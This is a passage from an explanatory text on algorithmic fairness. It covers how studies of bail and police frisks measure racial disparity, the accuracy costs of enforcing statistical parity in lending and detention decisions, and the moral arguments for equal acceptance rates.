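They also calculated limits without extending any line. If a judge releases 90% of defendants, the other 10% might all have committed misconduct if released, or none of them might have. Even these extremes leave a gap of four to seven points. With white defendants' risk at 34.6%, black defendants' risk would have to be 51.6% for the gap to disappear. That racial difference in risk is far larger than any of the lines produced.

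Some assumptions are harder to check. One is that judges affect misconduct only by releasing or detaining people, not, for instance, by setting bail in a way that makes released defendants more careful to appear in court. Another, made when adjusting for court and time, is that these affect every judge's decisions in much the same way. When Arnold and colleagues let the effects of time vary between judges, the estimates were similar but too imprecise to rule out a gap of zero.

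Grossman, Nyarko and Goel raise a more basic objection in *Reconciling Legal and Empirical Conceptions of Disparate Impact*. They argue that the measure suffers from infra-marginality, as Becker's test does, and so may not show what it seems to. They imagine a judge who knows whether each defendant has a 10% or a 40% chance of violating the terms of release, and who releases everyone at 10% and detains everyone at 40%.

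| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants at 10% risk, all released | 70 | 60 |
| Defendants at 40% risk, all detained | 30 | 40 |
| Released, of those who would not violate | 63 of 81 (78%) | 54 of 78 (69%) |
| Released, of those who would violate | 7 of 19 (37%) | 6 of 22 (27%) |

Arnold and colleagues' formula gives a remaining gap of about nine points, nearly all of the ten-point difference in release rates, even though the judge treated people with the same risk identically. The gap arises because nobody can tell at the hearing which defendants with a 40% risk would have behaved if released, and Group 2 has more defendants at that risk level. To shrink the gap, the judge would have to detain some low-risk people or release some high-risk ones.

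Simulations in the bail study support this objection. When Arnold and colleagues modelled judges who applied the same cut-off to both races and could assess risk equally well for both, the gap was still 3.9 or 6.2 points, depending on which race's figures they adjusted. The higher average risk among black defendants was enough to produce a gap. The 4.2-point gap alone therefore can't show that judges held black defendants to a stricter standard.

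Arnold and colleagues used a model of how judges form impressions of risk to compare the defendants whom judges only just released, which applies Becker's test to the right people. The estimated risk was 65.1% for the white defendants in this group and 57.6% for the black defendants, which suggests that judges held black defendants to a stricter standard. But the difference depends on the model and, with a standard error of 3.8 points, is only just distinguishable from chance.

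Grossman and colleagues are right that the measure is a poor test of whether a judge applied one standard, but it is better at showing which group is harmed more by judges' mistakes. By the rough figures above, judges detained 18% of the black defendants who would have given no trouble, compared with 14% of the white defendants who would have given none. That matters to the people in jail even if no judge could have known they would give no trouble.

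### Holding estimated risk constant

*Risk-adjusted regression*, the method Jung and colleagues proposed, compares people who looked equally risky at the time of the decision, rather than people who would have turned out the same. It works as follows for police frisks:

1. Take the people whom officers frisked, and fit a model that uses everything on record to predict whether a frisk finds a weapon.
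2. Use the model to estimate the risk for everyone officers stopped, including people they did not frisk.
3. Compare the frisk rates of different racial groups at the same estimated risk.
4. Work out how much the result could change if officers knew things they did not write down.

The comparison in step 3 uses an equation of the form

log(odds of a frisk) = θ for the person's group + g(estimated risk)

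where g is a curve fitted to the data. If θ is set to zero for white people, e raised to the power of another group's θ is that group's odds of a frisk relative to white people with the same risk. A recorded factor can justify a frisk only so far as it helps to predict a weapon, which deals with included-variable bias. "Furtive movements", for example, were correlated with race but were a poor guide to who was armed.

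Jung and colleagues estimated risk from New York stops in 2008 and 2009, then compared frisk rates in 2010 and 2011.

| Held constant | Odds of a frisk, black relative to white | Odds of a frisk, Hispanic relative to white |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | about 1.7 | about 1.7 |
| Everything recorded before the frisk | about 1.2 | about 1.2 |
| Estimated risk | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Estimated risk and location | 2.0 | 1.6 |

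Adjusting for risk made the disparity larger, because the white people whom officers stopped were more likely to be armed. An estimated 2.7% of them carried weapons, compared with 1.5% of the black people and 1.7% of the Hispanic people. Officers also paid little attention to risk, frisking more than 40% of even the least risky people.

A single odds ratio can still hide differences between levels of risk. Officers frisked low-risk Hispanic people more often than low-risk black people, but the order reversed at high risk. Which group fared worse overall therefore depends on how the analyst averages over those levels.

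The second step is the weakest. It assumes that frisked and unfrisked people with the same record were equally likely to be armed. If officers frisked the people who gave suspicious answers, the model will overestimate the risk of everyone else. To test this, Jung and colleagues assumed that an unrecorded fact triples both the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon, and that it may be more common in one group. They still found that officers frisked black and Hispanic people more often than white people with the same risk.

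They chose tripling after an experiment on artificial data in which they deleted 20 recorded reasons for stops. The range they calculated easily included the true disparity. This is reassuring, though what officers notice but don't record could matter more than the reasons they write on the form.

A newer version of the test replaces the imagined fact with a single number, as Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues explain in *Supporting Information for Measuring Disparate Impact in Human and Machine Decisions*. The analyst supposes that estimated risks are wrong by at most ε on average:

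(1/n) Σ |true risk − estimated risk| ≤ ε

A program then finds the largest and smallest disparity consistent with that error and with the rate at which searches of each group succeeded. Readers can judge what value of ε is plausible. When only about 2% of people are armed, an average error of one percentage point is already large.

Grossman and colleagues applied the same approach to about 1.5 million stops by California police in 2022. Officers searched black and Hispanic people considerably more often than white people with similar estimated risk. Grossman and colleagues also found policies that would recover more contraband with fewer searches and smaller racial gaps. Such policies help show whether the police could have avoided the gap without recovering less contraband, which a disparity alone does not show.

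### Filling in what nobody observed

Every method that predicts the missing outcomes risks creating a gap of its own. Valdrighi and colleagues show how. Let r be the share of a group that the bank refused, and ε the average amount by which a model overestimates repayment among those people. When an auditor compares two groups' repayment prospects, then

estimated gap = true gap + (r₁ε₁ − r₀ε₀)

Suppose 70% of women and 70% of men would repay, and the model overestimates repayment by ten points among refused people of both sexes. If the bank refused 60% of women and 40% of men, the auditor will estimate that 76% of women and 74% of men would repay. The estimates differ by two points even though the model's error is the same for refused women and refused men.

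*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that when judges see things that the records omit, an analyst can generally calculate only a range of possible answers. An exact answer requires that people with the same recorded facts be alike whether or not their outcomes are observed, and that every kind of person have some chance of being accepted. A bank that refuses everybody below a fixed score breaks the second requirement, because none of its customers have scores that low.

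One remedy is to accept a few people whom the decision maker would normally refuse and observe their outcomes. Valdrighi and colleagues built a learning program that benefits from this kind of exploration. In partly simulated tests, it did about as well on fairness as a program given every outcome. A bank could afford to run such an experiment with small loans. A court could hardly release dangerous defendants at random, but New York's rota unintentionally provided similar information because some defendants happened to get a lenient judge.

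In some medical cases even that is impossible. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies predictions of neurological recovery, where treatment decisions determine whether anyone ever sees the outcome. It checks predictions against the recorded outcome when that is certain, and otherwise against experts' guesses about what would have happened. These guesses are better than nothing, but they would hide the decision maker's prejudices if the experts shared them.

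### Outcomes and desert

Even if an auditor solved all these problems and knew what the official record would have shown for every defendant, that record would show arrests rather than offences, so it would depend partly on how closely the police watch each group. Corbett-Davies and Goel report that researchers consider this problem less serious for violent crime than for minor offences such as drug use, and often use arrests for violent crime instead.

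Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that if police are quicker to rearrest black defendants, their study overstates black defendants' risk and understates the disparity. They therefore repeated the analysis using only missed court dates, which depend less on policing, and got similar results. Missed court dates also fit the law better, because New York told its judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would not return to court. When they used only arrests for violent crime, the remaining gap was 6.8 points.

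Even a perfect record of offences would cover the wrong period, because at the bail hearing the defendant has not yet missed a court date or committed the new offence. The Temporality Principle holds that nobody can deserve something now because of what they will do later. If so, a likely future offence cannot make detention deserved. The alleged crime that led to the arrest cannot make it deserved either, because judges at this stage are not supposed to assess guilt or punishment, as Arnold and colleagues note. Detention before trial may be justified as a way to protect the public or the trial, much as quarantine can be justified to protect people from disease even if the person quarantined has done nothing to deserve it.

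A court that detained everyone who would have committed misconduct, and nobody else, would have a remaining gap of zero and no errors. It might still have detained only people who didn't deserve it. A defendant who has already skipped three hearings may deserve less trust, but that bases what the defendant deserves on past conduct. The auditor should then compare people with the same history of missed hearings rather than people who would go on to behave the same way.

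Outcomes are better evidence of desert when they reveal something that was already true of the person. If a scholarship is for mathematical ability, good results afterwards suggest that the winner had that ability when the committee chose. Loan repayment is less informative because it depends on events such as inheritances and floods as well as the borrower's habits. Any weapon that a frisk finds was already there when the officer decided to frisk the person. But a frisk is meant to keep the officer safe, and it can be justified even if the person doesn't deserve it.

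The bail study measures how unequally judges detained people who would have behaved alike if released, and the frisk study measures how unequally officers searched people who seemed equally likely to be armed. Both treat the groups' risks as given. Arnold and colleagues say that differences in risk may themselves come from heavier policing or from discrimination in housing and jobs, and that their measure leaves those injustices out.

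Both findings matter even if nobody deserves to go to jail for what they might do. In that case, detention is a burden that some people bear for everyone else's safety, and that is a strong reason to object when it falls more heavily on one race.

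## Forcing equal rates, and what that does to prediction

A decision maker can also try to remove a gap like those measured in the bail and frisk studies. Beech Bank, which lends to 60 of 100 people in group a and 30 of 100 in group b, could satisfy statistical parity by lending to 45 in each group. But if Beech already lends to exactly the people who would repay, it would have to refuse 15 good borrowers in group a and lend to 15 people in group b who would default.

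Parity depends on how often each group gets a loan, regardless of which members get one. This makes it a different aim from accuracy, which depends on whether each decision matches that person's outcome. A bank that tossed a coin for every applicant would come close to parity but be wrong about half the time.

### The fewest errors that equal rates allow

Let q₁ and q₂ be the two groups' base rates, and let w₁ and w₂ be the groups' shares of all applicants. Suppose the bank accepts the same fraction r of each group.

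1. As with mismatches, a group's error rate is at least the distance between the share who get loans and the share who would repay. That is |r − q₁| in group 1 and |r − q₂| in group 2.
2. The overall error rate is therefore at least w₁|r − q₁| + w₂|r − q₂|.
3. Replacing both weights with the smaller one cannot increase this sum, so the error rate is at least min(w₁, w₂) × (|r − q₁| + |r − q₂|).
4. The distance from q₁ to r plus the distance from r to q₂ is never less than the distance from q₁ to q₂. Hence

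**overall error rate ≥ min(w₁, w₂) × |q₁ − q₂|**

Beech has two groups of equal size with base rates of 60% and 30%, so any rule that approves both groups at the same rate is wrong for at least 0.5 × 0.30 = 15% of applicants, or 30 of 200. A bank that could foresee every outcome would make exactly 30 errors at any common approval rate between 30% and 60%. At 60%, all 30 errors are loans to members of group b who default, and at 30%, they are all refusals of members of group a who would have repaid. The bound counts both kinds of error equally, though the bank and its applicants might consider one worse than the other.

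Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved a version without the weights, in which the two groups' error rates sum to at least |q₁ − q₂|. At least one group must therefore have an error rate of half the gap or more. They point out that the overall error rate can be small even when the rate for a minority group is large. If group b were only 5% of Beech's applicants, the bank could keep lending to 60% of each group and be wrong about only 1.5% of all applicants, but the errors would all be in group b, where 30% of decisions would be wrong.

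The bound is a minimum for all errors, which is different from the number of errors that parity adds. Suppose the bank's information is poorer:

| | Chance of repaying, better half of the group | Chance of repaying, other half | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group a | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| Group b | 55% | 5% | 30% |

A bank that lends to everyone more likely than not to repay will accept half of each group. This rule satisfies parity, and no other rule based on these scores would make fewer errors, so requiring parity adds no errors. The bank's error rate is 22.5%. If it could later predict repayment perfectly, that rate would fall to zero without parity but only to 15% with it. Better prediction can therefore increase the number of errors that parity adds.

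### The conditional version

Conditional statistical parity requires equal acceptance rates only within strata, so the same argument applies to each stratum separately. A perfect predictor accepts exactly the people who would repay, so each group's acceptance rate in a stratum equals its base rate there. The predictor satisfies conditional statistical parity only if the groups' base rates match in every stratum.

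| | Would repay, group a | Would repay, group b |
|---|---|---|
| No missed payments | 525 of 700 (75%) | 75 of 100 (75%) |
| Some missed payments | 75 of 300 (25%) | 225 of 900 (25%) |
| Everyone | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 300 of 1,000 (30%) |

Here a perfect predictor satisfies conditional parity despite an overall gap of 30 points. If only 65 of the 100 people in group b with clean records would repay, conditional parity would force at least ten errors in that stratum. In general,

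overall error rate ≥ Σ (n_l / n) × min(w₁, w₂ in stratum l) × |q₁ − q₂ in stratum l|

*Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case* (2024) notes that a system can keep more of its usefulness under conditional parity than under plain parity, because conditional parity allows some differences between groups. This is often, but not always, true. In the invented university described earlier, men and women were both accepted at 30% overall, with a ten-point gap inside each programme. If the people accepted were exactly those who would graduate, plain parity would require no change, but conditional parity would force errors in both programmes.

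### Who bears the errors

When base rates differ, equal acceptance rates also affect how errors fall on each group. Let t be the share of a group's repayers whom the bank accepts, and f the share of its defaulters whom it accepts. The group's acceptance rate is then

r = q·t + (1 − q)·f

If t and f are the same in both groups, subtracting one group's equation from the other's gives r₁ − r₂ = (q₁ − q₂)(t − f). Bargh and colleagues use this to show that the acceptance rates can be equal only if the base rates are equal or t equals f. In the second case, repayers are no more likely than defaulters to get a loan, so the bank's decisions predict repayment no better than a lottery would.

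In their invented mortgage example, 10% of young workers and 33% of experienced workers would repay on time. They compare three ways the bank could pick applications for closer inspection.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young workers picked | 30% | 34% | 30% |
| Experienced workers picked | 30% | 43% | 30% |
| Repayers picked, in each group | 30% | 70% | 70% |
| Non-repayers picked, young | 30% | 30% | 26% |
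| Non-repayers picked, experienced | 30% | 30% | 10% |

A has equal rates of every kind but predicts no better than chance. B treats people with the same outcome alike but violates parity. C picks as many repayers as B and satisfies parity, but it is more than twice as likely to pick a young worker who would not repay as an experienced worker who would not repay.

### Separate thresholds for each group

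The simplest way to force equal rates is to use a different cut-off for each group. Take ten applicants from each of two groups, with these estimated chances of repaying:

- group a: 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.50, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10
- group b: 0.80, 0.65, 0.45, 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05, 0.05

The bank has money for six loans. With a single threshold of 0.70, it lends to five people in group a and one in group b, and can expect 5.0 of the six to repay. To equalise the rates, it ranks each group separately and accepts the top three in each. The thresholds become 0.85 for group a and 0.45 for group b, and the expected number of repayments falls to 4.6. Two applicants from group a, with scores of 0.80 and 0.70, lose their loans to two from group b with scores of 0.65 and 0.45.

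This method works on any existing model that produces scores, but the bank must know each applicant's group and use it in the decision. Some versions also involve chance. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) reports that identical runs of a popular program for setting such thresholds gave different results. The program chose at random between thresholds for some people, so the same applicant could get a loan on one run and be refused on the next.

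### How equal overall rates can create a reverse gap

Separate thresholds for whole groups do not account for any legitimate reason for different rates. Suppose the invented university had accepted men and women at the same rate within each programme, 20% in medicine and 40% in computer science. Because most women applied to medicine, it would have accepted 24% of women and 36% of men overall. To bring both to 30% without changing the size of either programme, it would have to move 60 places from men to women. The table shows the result if it moves 30 in each programme.

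| | Women accepted | Men accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, before | 160 of 800 (20%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| Medicine, after | 190 of 800 (24%) | 10 of 200 (5%) |
| Computer science, before | 80 of 200 (40%) | 320 of 800 (40%) |
| Computer science, after | 110 of 200 (55%) | 290 of 800 (36%) |
| Both programmes, after | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 300 of 1,000 (30%) |

The overall gap is gone, but a man's chance of a place is now about 19 percentage points lower than that of a woman applying to the same programme. Žliobaitė and colleagues found the same effect in real data. In American census records on income, two methods that equalised overall rates left men worse off than women who worked the same hours, and the difference was larger when the comparison held marital status constant. In Dutch census records, the reverse gap appeared among people with the same level of education.

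### Relabelling borderline cases within strata

Žliobaitė and colleagues proposed *local massaging* to avoid this. It changes the past decisions from which a model learns:

1. Divide the applicants into strata. In each, set a target rate halfway between the men's and women's acceptance rates, as in the method for splitting a gap into explained and unexplained parts.
2. Train a model in each stratum to rank applicants by how likely they were to be accepted.
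3. Rank men and women separately. Relabel the lowest-ranked accepted men as refused, and the highest-ranked refused women as accepted, until both sexes reach the target.
4. Train the final model on the altered records.

At the university in its original form, medicine accepted 15% of women and 25% of men, so the target is 20%. The method relabels 40 women as accepted and ten men as refused. In computer science, it relabels ten women and 40 men. Changing 100 of the 2,000 labels removes the gap in both programmes but leaves the 12-point overall gap that results from the choice of programme.

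A second method, *local preferential sampling*, keeps every label but changes how often each person appears in the training data. In medicine, it would delete refused women who came close to acceptance and add second copies of accepted women who came close to refusal, then do the opposite for men. Reaching the target takes 40 deletions and 40 copies among the women. (The paper's pseudo-code halves these numbers, which would close only half the gap.)

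On the American data, both methods reduced the unexplained gap to nearly zero, except in one case involving the "husband" and "wife" field. They worked less well on the Dutch data, where sex was less closely linked to the other factors. Changing the training data does not guarantee that a model trained on it will produce equal rates.

### Adjusting the scores

A third approach changes the scores and then applies one threshold to everyone. Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe a 2015 proposal by Feldman and colleagues to replace each person's score with their percentile within their group. Someone riskier than 90% of black defendants would then get the same new score as someone riskier than 90% of white defendants.

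*Fair Regression under Demographic Parity* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) works out which common set of scores loses the least accuracy. Squared error is smallest when the score at each rank is the average of the groups' scores at that rank, weighted by group size. The third-ranked applicants in the two lists above had scores of 0.85 and 0.45, so with groups of equal size both get 0.65. A threshold of 0.65 then accepts three people from each group, as the separate thresholds did. But 0.65 no longer matches either applicant's chance of repaying, which matters if the bank also uses the score to set an interest rate.

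*Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (Wang, Zhang and Wong, 2026) lets the user choose how much difference between the groups may remain. One version limits the gap at every rank. With a limit of 0.20, the third-ranked applicants in the two groups would get 0.75 and 0.55, which still average 0.65.

Other methods build the constraint into training. *Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport* (2024) does this for conditional parity, comparing the groups only at values of the legitimate factors that occur in both. Another family of methods transforms the applicants' data so that nothing in it reveals their group, then trains an ordinary model on the result. Zhao and Gordon proved their bound with that family in mind, but the bound applies to every method that achieves parity.

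### The best policy under each constraint

Corbett-Davies and colleagues asked which policy does the least damage to public safety while keeping rates equal. They considered a court that detains some defendants before trial. Here the outcome Y is 1 if the defendant would commit a violent crime if released. Let p be the probability of that, given everything the court can see, and let c be the cost of detaining one person, measured in violent crimes prevented. Detaining a defendant then has an expected benefit of p − c, and the value of a policy d is

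u = E[d × (p − c)]

where d is 1 for people the court detains and 0 for everyone else, and E means the average over all defendants. The theorem gives the best policy in three cases:

- With no constraint, the court detains everyone whose p is at least c.
- Under statistical parity, it uses a separate threshold for each racial group.
- Under conditional statistical parity, it uses a separate threshold for each racial group in each stratum.

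The first case follows from the formula, because detaining someone whose p is below c has a negative value. In the second case, the groups share a detention rate. Whatever that rate is, if the court has detained one member of a group and released a riskier one, swapping them prevents more crime and leaves the rates unchanged. The court should therefore detain the riskiest people in each group, which means using a threshold within each group. It then only has to choose the rate. As the rate rises, the additional people detained are less and less risky, so each increase helps less than the one before, and there is a single best rate. The same reasoning within each stratum gives the third case.

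At the best detention rate under parity, detaining slightly more people from every group would bring no net benefit, so the groups' thresholds, weighted by group size, average to c. Suppose black and white defendants are equally numerous and c is 0.15. The thresholds might then be 0.20 for black defendants and 0.10 for white defendants. The court would release a black defendant with a 15% risk and detain a white defendant with the same risk. Corbett-Davies and colleagues see a conflict between detaining groups at equal rates and holding individuals to the same standard. They add that American courts would probably subject such racial thresholds to strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test.

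Local massaging also leads to separate thresholds, but generally not the best ones. The version Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe keeps the number of people detained in each stratum fixed, and changing those numbers might prevent more crime.

Even when base rates are equal, applying the same risk threshold to everyone can produce unequal detention rates. If every white defendant has a 20% risk, while half of black defendants have a 5% risk and half have a 35% risk, both groups average 20%. A court with a threshold of 30% will detain half of the black defendants and none of the white ones.

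### Broward County

To measure the size of this conflict in practice, Corbett-Davies and colleagues used records of 3,377 black and white defendants in Broward County, Florida. All had received scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that rates defendants' risk of reoffending. They built their own risk model from the same records, leaving out race. The new model predicted arrests for violent crime within two years slightly better than COMPAS.

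They then found the best thresholds under each constraint, always detaining 30% of defendants, the share COMPAS rated medium or high risk. A "low-risk" detainee is one the court would release if it considered only safety.

| Constraint | Low-risk share of detainees | Estimated rise in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | 17% | 9% |
| Equal detention rates among people who would not commit a violent crime | 14% | 7% |
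| Conditional statistical parity (prior convictions) | 10% | 4% |

If a court detained 300 of 1,000 defendants under parity, 51 of those detained would be low-risk people, and 51 riskier defendants would be released in their place. Without any constraint, a single threshold detained 40% of black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among those who committed no violent crime, it detained 32% of black defendants and 14% of white defendants.

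This 2017 study did much to spread the idea that fairness involves a trade-off, but its figures depend on several choices. The theorem assumes that all violent crimes are equally harmful and that all detentions are too, although jailing the only carer of small children surely does more harm. Corbett-Davies and colleagues say that the mathematics can allow for such differences, but that they are hard to estimate. The formula also counts only immediate effects. If detention makes people lose their jobs and turn to crime later, a policy that detains fewer people may look worse in the table than it is.

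The rise in crime also depends on holding the detention rate at 30%. A court could adopt parity and detain more people to compensate, or detain fewer people of both races and accept more crime. Corbett-Davies and colleagues suggest ways to reduce the harm without racial thresholds, such as gathering better data, raising the threshold for everyone, or supervising risky defendants in the community instead of jailing them.

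A single threshold also doesn't prove that a court holds everyone to one standard, because whoever produces the scores can manipulate them. In another of their examples, 20% of both black and white defendants would reoffend, and the court detains anyone with a risk above 30%. A malicious official separates black defendants into groups with risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, but ignores individual information about white defendants and scores them all at 20%. The scores are accurate on average for both races, yet the court detains only black defendants. An auditor therefore has to check how the scores were made as well as where the threshold is.

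### What recent studies find

Studies from 2026 report losses in accuracy ranging from almost nothing to 16 percentage points. Wang and colleagues predicted the incomes of Californian adults from census data and measured accuracy by R², the share of the variation in log income that a model explains. Removing over 90% of the gap between predictions for white and non-white people reduced R² by 0.0078, from about 0.58. With three racial groups, the largest gap fell by 71% and R² fell by 0.0099.

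Removing the last part of a gap tends to add the most error. In one simulation, removing almost half of the gap added about a quarter as much error as full parity did. In a simulated classification task, reducing the largest gap in scores by 35% lowered accuracy from 76.7% to 74.6%, while adjusting for full parity lowered it to 70.2%. A decision maker who can tolerate a small gap may avoid much of the added error.

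Narla tested group thresholds in eight evaluations, which drew on seven sources of data. These are the accuracy costs, where the study could calculate them:

| Data | Accuracy lost (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| COMPAS; census income | 3.5 or less |
| American health survey | 7.1 to 13.3 |
| Law school, three models | 1.0, 14.8 and 15.9 |

The three law school models reduced the gap by nearly the same amount, 96% to 97%, so the choice of model affected the loss in predictive performance far more than the degree of equality did. But that loss reflects a change of objective as well as parity. The program chose thresholds to maximise the average of two accuracy rates, one for people with the outcome and one for people without it, while the original models used an ordinary threshold. As Narla says, separating the two effects would require a model with the new objective and no parity constraint.

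One result shows that a decision maker can reach parity by treating everyone worse. A model of loan defaults had flagged the poorest quarter of borrowers 2.8 times as often as the richest. The parity constraint brought the ratio down to 0.97, but it also raised the share flagged from under 4% of borrowers to about 40% in every income band, twice the actual default rate. The constraint also widened three of the four gaps that were originally under five points, including one in a model of agricultural lending that grew from 0.9 to 3.1 points.

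Narla's small loss of accuracy on COMPAS data and the 9% rise in violent crime come from studies of different groups and outcomes, but even a single policy can produce both kinds of figure. Suppose a court has 1,000 defendants, and the ones it releases would commit 110 violent crimes. The court then changes its policy, releasing 51 people it would have detained and detaining 51 others whose risk is 20 percentage points lower. This adds about ten violent crimes, a rise of 9%. It also adds about ten wrong releases and ten wrong detentions, which together lower accuracy by two percentage points. Measuring the effects of parity therefore requires the number of people harmed as well as the accuracy.

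A measured loss of accuracy may also come from a poor method rather than from parity itself. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) estimates the best accuracy achievable with group-specific thresholds for each size of gap between groups. It uses each person's estimated probability of the outcome instead of a yes-or-no label. A company whose model falls well short of the estimated limit can improve the model's accuracy, its equality between groups, or both.

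*Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), a study of property tax assessments, cites research that made models both fairer and more accurate by collecting more data or correcting for bias in existing data. Fairness there usually means equal error rates, and better information can lower both groups' error rates together. But when the groups' base rates differ, requiring equal decision rates forces a minimum amount of error that better information cannot reduce. More data helps with parity only if it shows that the base rates were closer than the records suggested.

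### When lost accuracy is no loss

All these costs measure disagreement with recorded outcomes, and the record itself may be wrong. Recall the manager who hired 40 of 100 men and only ten of 100 equally qualified women. Suppose 40 people of each sex were qualified, and the manager hired nobody who was not. If the company treats these decisions as the correct answers, two models score as follows:

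| | Women hired | Agreement with the manager | Agreement with who was qualified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the manager | 10 | 100% | 85% |
| Hires everyone who was qualified | 40 | 85% | 100% |

The recorded base rates are 40% and 10%, so by the bound above, any model with equal rates must disagree with the manager at least 15% of the time. A report on the second model would attribute a 15-point loss of accuracy to fairness, even though the model had only stopped reproducing the manager's prejudice.

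Equal rates do not guarantee this improvement. Suppose the company keeps the manager's choices and hires another 30 women at random from the other 90. On average, ten of the 30 will be qualified. The company then overlooks 20 qualified women and hires 20 unqualified ones, so it makes 40 mistakes where the manager made 30. To do better than the manager, it needs a way to find the women who should have been hired. Local massaging picks women just below the line, which is sensible if the manager marked every woman down by the same amount, but not if he threw away half the women's applications unread. Žliobaitė and colleagues found that their methods lowered accuracy by at most 5%, but they measured accuracy against the original, discriminatory labels, so that figure doesn't show whether the decisions got better or worse.

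Equalising rates in the data can also hide a disparity. Narla cites a 2026 study by Sariola and colleagues in which resampled hiring data appeared to achieve parity by the usual measures. A disparity of about 10% remained when they used data from audit studies, in which researchers typically send employers matched applications that differ only in the applicant's group.

In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) raise this objection to Corbett-Davies and colleagues. Using causal methods on the COMPAS records, they find racial bias in the data and more bias in the predictions of standard models trained on that data. They argue that rearrests reflect policing as well as crime, so a fairness constraint that lowers accuracy at predicting rearrests may not lower accuracy at predicting crime, and may even raise it.

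Cofone and Khern-am-nuai are right that accuracy on biased records is a poor measure of what is lost by enforcing fairness. If two groups offend equally often and differ only in how often the police catch them, their true base rates are equal and the bound falls to zero. But Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also say that there are no reliable figures on who commits crimes, and without them it is as hard to show that the loss is zero as to show that it is 9%. The objection is also weaker for the violent crimes counted by Corbett-Davies and colleagues, who cite research in which the racial makeup of people arrested for violent offences matched victims' reports and offenders' own accounts.

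Loan records are less open to the objection, because whether a borrower repaid is a fact. They may still mislead if, for example, the bank gave one group worse terms that made repayment harder.

To test whether lost accuracy matters, an employer can have assessors grade a random sample of old applications, including ones the manager refused, without knowing the applicants' sex. It can then compare both models' predictions with the new grades. If the model with equal rates matches these grades more often than the old model does, its lower accuracy on the manager's records is no reason to reject it.

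## When equal rates are morally called for

An employer that checks its old decisions against blind assessments may find that hiring men and women at equal rates wouldn't make its decisions much less accurate. If it would, someone has to argue that equal rates are worth the lost accuracy. The usual arguments begin with the difference between what people are like and what the records show about them.

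### Qualities and their stand-ins

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, divide a decision into three "spaces":

- The *construct space* contains the qualities that the decision should ideally depend on, such as a university applicant's perseverance.
- The *observed space* contains the measurements that stand in for those qualities, such as a score on a questionnaire about perseverance.
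- The *decision space* contains the results, such as admission or rejection.

An admissions office sees only measurements, such as test scores, so it has to assume something about the qualities behind them. Friedler and colleagues describe two possible assumptions. Under *what you see is what you get*, the measurements are accurate, so applicants who differ a little in ability also differ a little in their scores. Under *we're all equal*, the groups have nearly the same distribution of ability, even if their scores differ.

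Suppose 60% of group a and 30% of group b pass an entrance test. If the test is accurate, an office that admits both groups at the same rate will turn away well-prepared applicants and accept weaker ones. It should treat applicants with similar scores alike, although no yes-or-no decision can do this perfectly, because two nearly identical people may fall on opposite sides of the pass mark. If the groups are equally able, the test underrates group b, and admitting everyone who passed would repeat that mistake. Friedler and colleagues cite research suggesting that verbal questions on the SAT, an American admissions test, work differently for African Americans. They prove that if the groups are equal, a method that treats them alike will not discriminate. They say a process discriminates if, in going from people's qualities to decisions, it distorts the differences between groups more than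 the differences within them.

A biased test does not by itself justify equal rates. If 60% of group a and 50% of group b are able, the test has widened a 10-point gap to 30 points, and equal rates would remove the real 10-point gap as well as the 20 points the test added.

Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews*, offer a criterion that covers such cases. A model must not amplify disparity, which it does if the gap in its decisions is larger than the gap in the underlying quality. When the groups are equal in that quality, any gap in decisions amplifies disparity, so the criterion requires statistical parity. When the measurements are accurate, the gap in decisions may be as large as the gap in base rates. Equalized odds keeps it within that limit, because the gap in decisions then equals the gap in base rates multiplied by a number no greater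 than 1, as the formula in the last section shows.

Yeom and Tschantz think neither assumption is likely to be true in practice, so they add a range of assumptions between the two, with a number for how biased the data are. By their criterion, the admissions office could accept a gap of up to ten points. But that number has to come from outside the file, since a biased test and an accurate one can produce the same scores.

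"We're all equal" can also mean that decisions should ignore differences in ability that groups may have today, because those differences come only from things outside their members' control, such as bad schools. Friedler and colleagues use one axiom for both meanings because the mathematics is the same. They draw on the economist John Roemer, who argued that society should level the playing field up to some point in a person's life and hold people responsible for their own efforts after that. One might accept this reason for equal rates in admitting eleven-year-olds to a school but not in appointing surgeons.

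### Innate potential and "life's bias"

Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2021), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, think that the two meanings need separate moral arguments. To tell them apart, they add a fourth space for *innate potential*, an idea they take from the philosopher John Rawls. For a sales job, the stages are:

**inborn potential → actual selling ability → CV and interview → decision**

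Hertweck and colleagues use *life's bias* to mean the circumstances, such as school quality or parents' income, that lead people with the same potential to develop different abilities. *Measurement bias* makes equal abilities look unequal when they are measured. They illustrate both with an example from Reuben Binns, in which women's credit histories look worse than men's. Lenders may have been more lenient with men who paid late than with women who did, which would be measurement bias. Or women may more often have been single parents and found it harder to repay, which would be life's bias.

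They then build a rule for when parity is due:

1. They begin with what Friedler and colleagues' argument literally implies. Parity is due exactly when the groups have equal abilities now and the measurements are biased. This does nothing for the single mothers, who really do find it harder to repay.
2. They extend the rule by analogy. People are no more responsible for the circumstances they grew up in than for a biased test, so it seems unfair to make them bear the cost of either. Parity is now due exactly when the groups have equal potential and there is measurement bias or life's bias.
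3. They restrict the rule to injustice, because some of life's bias is harmless. Reading bedtime stories to children may raise their IQ, and on some views this is never unjust, even if the habit is more common in some cultures than in others.

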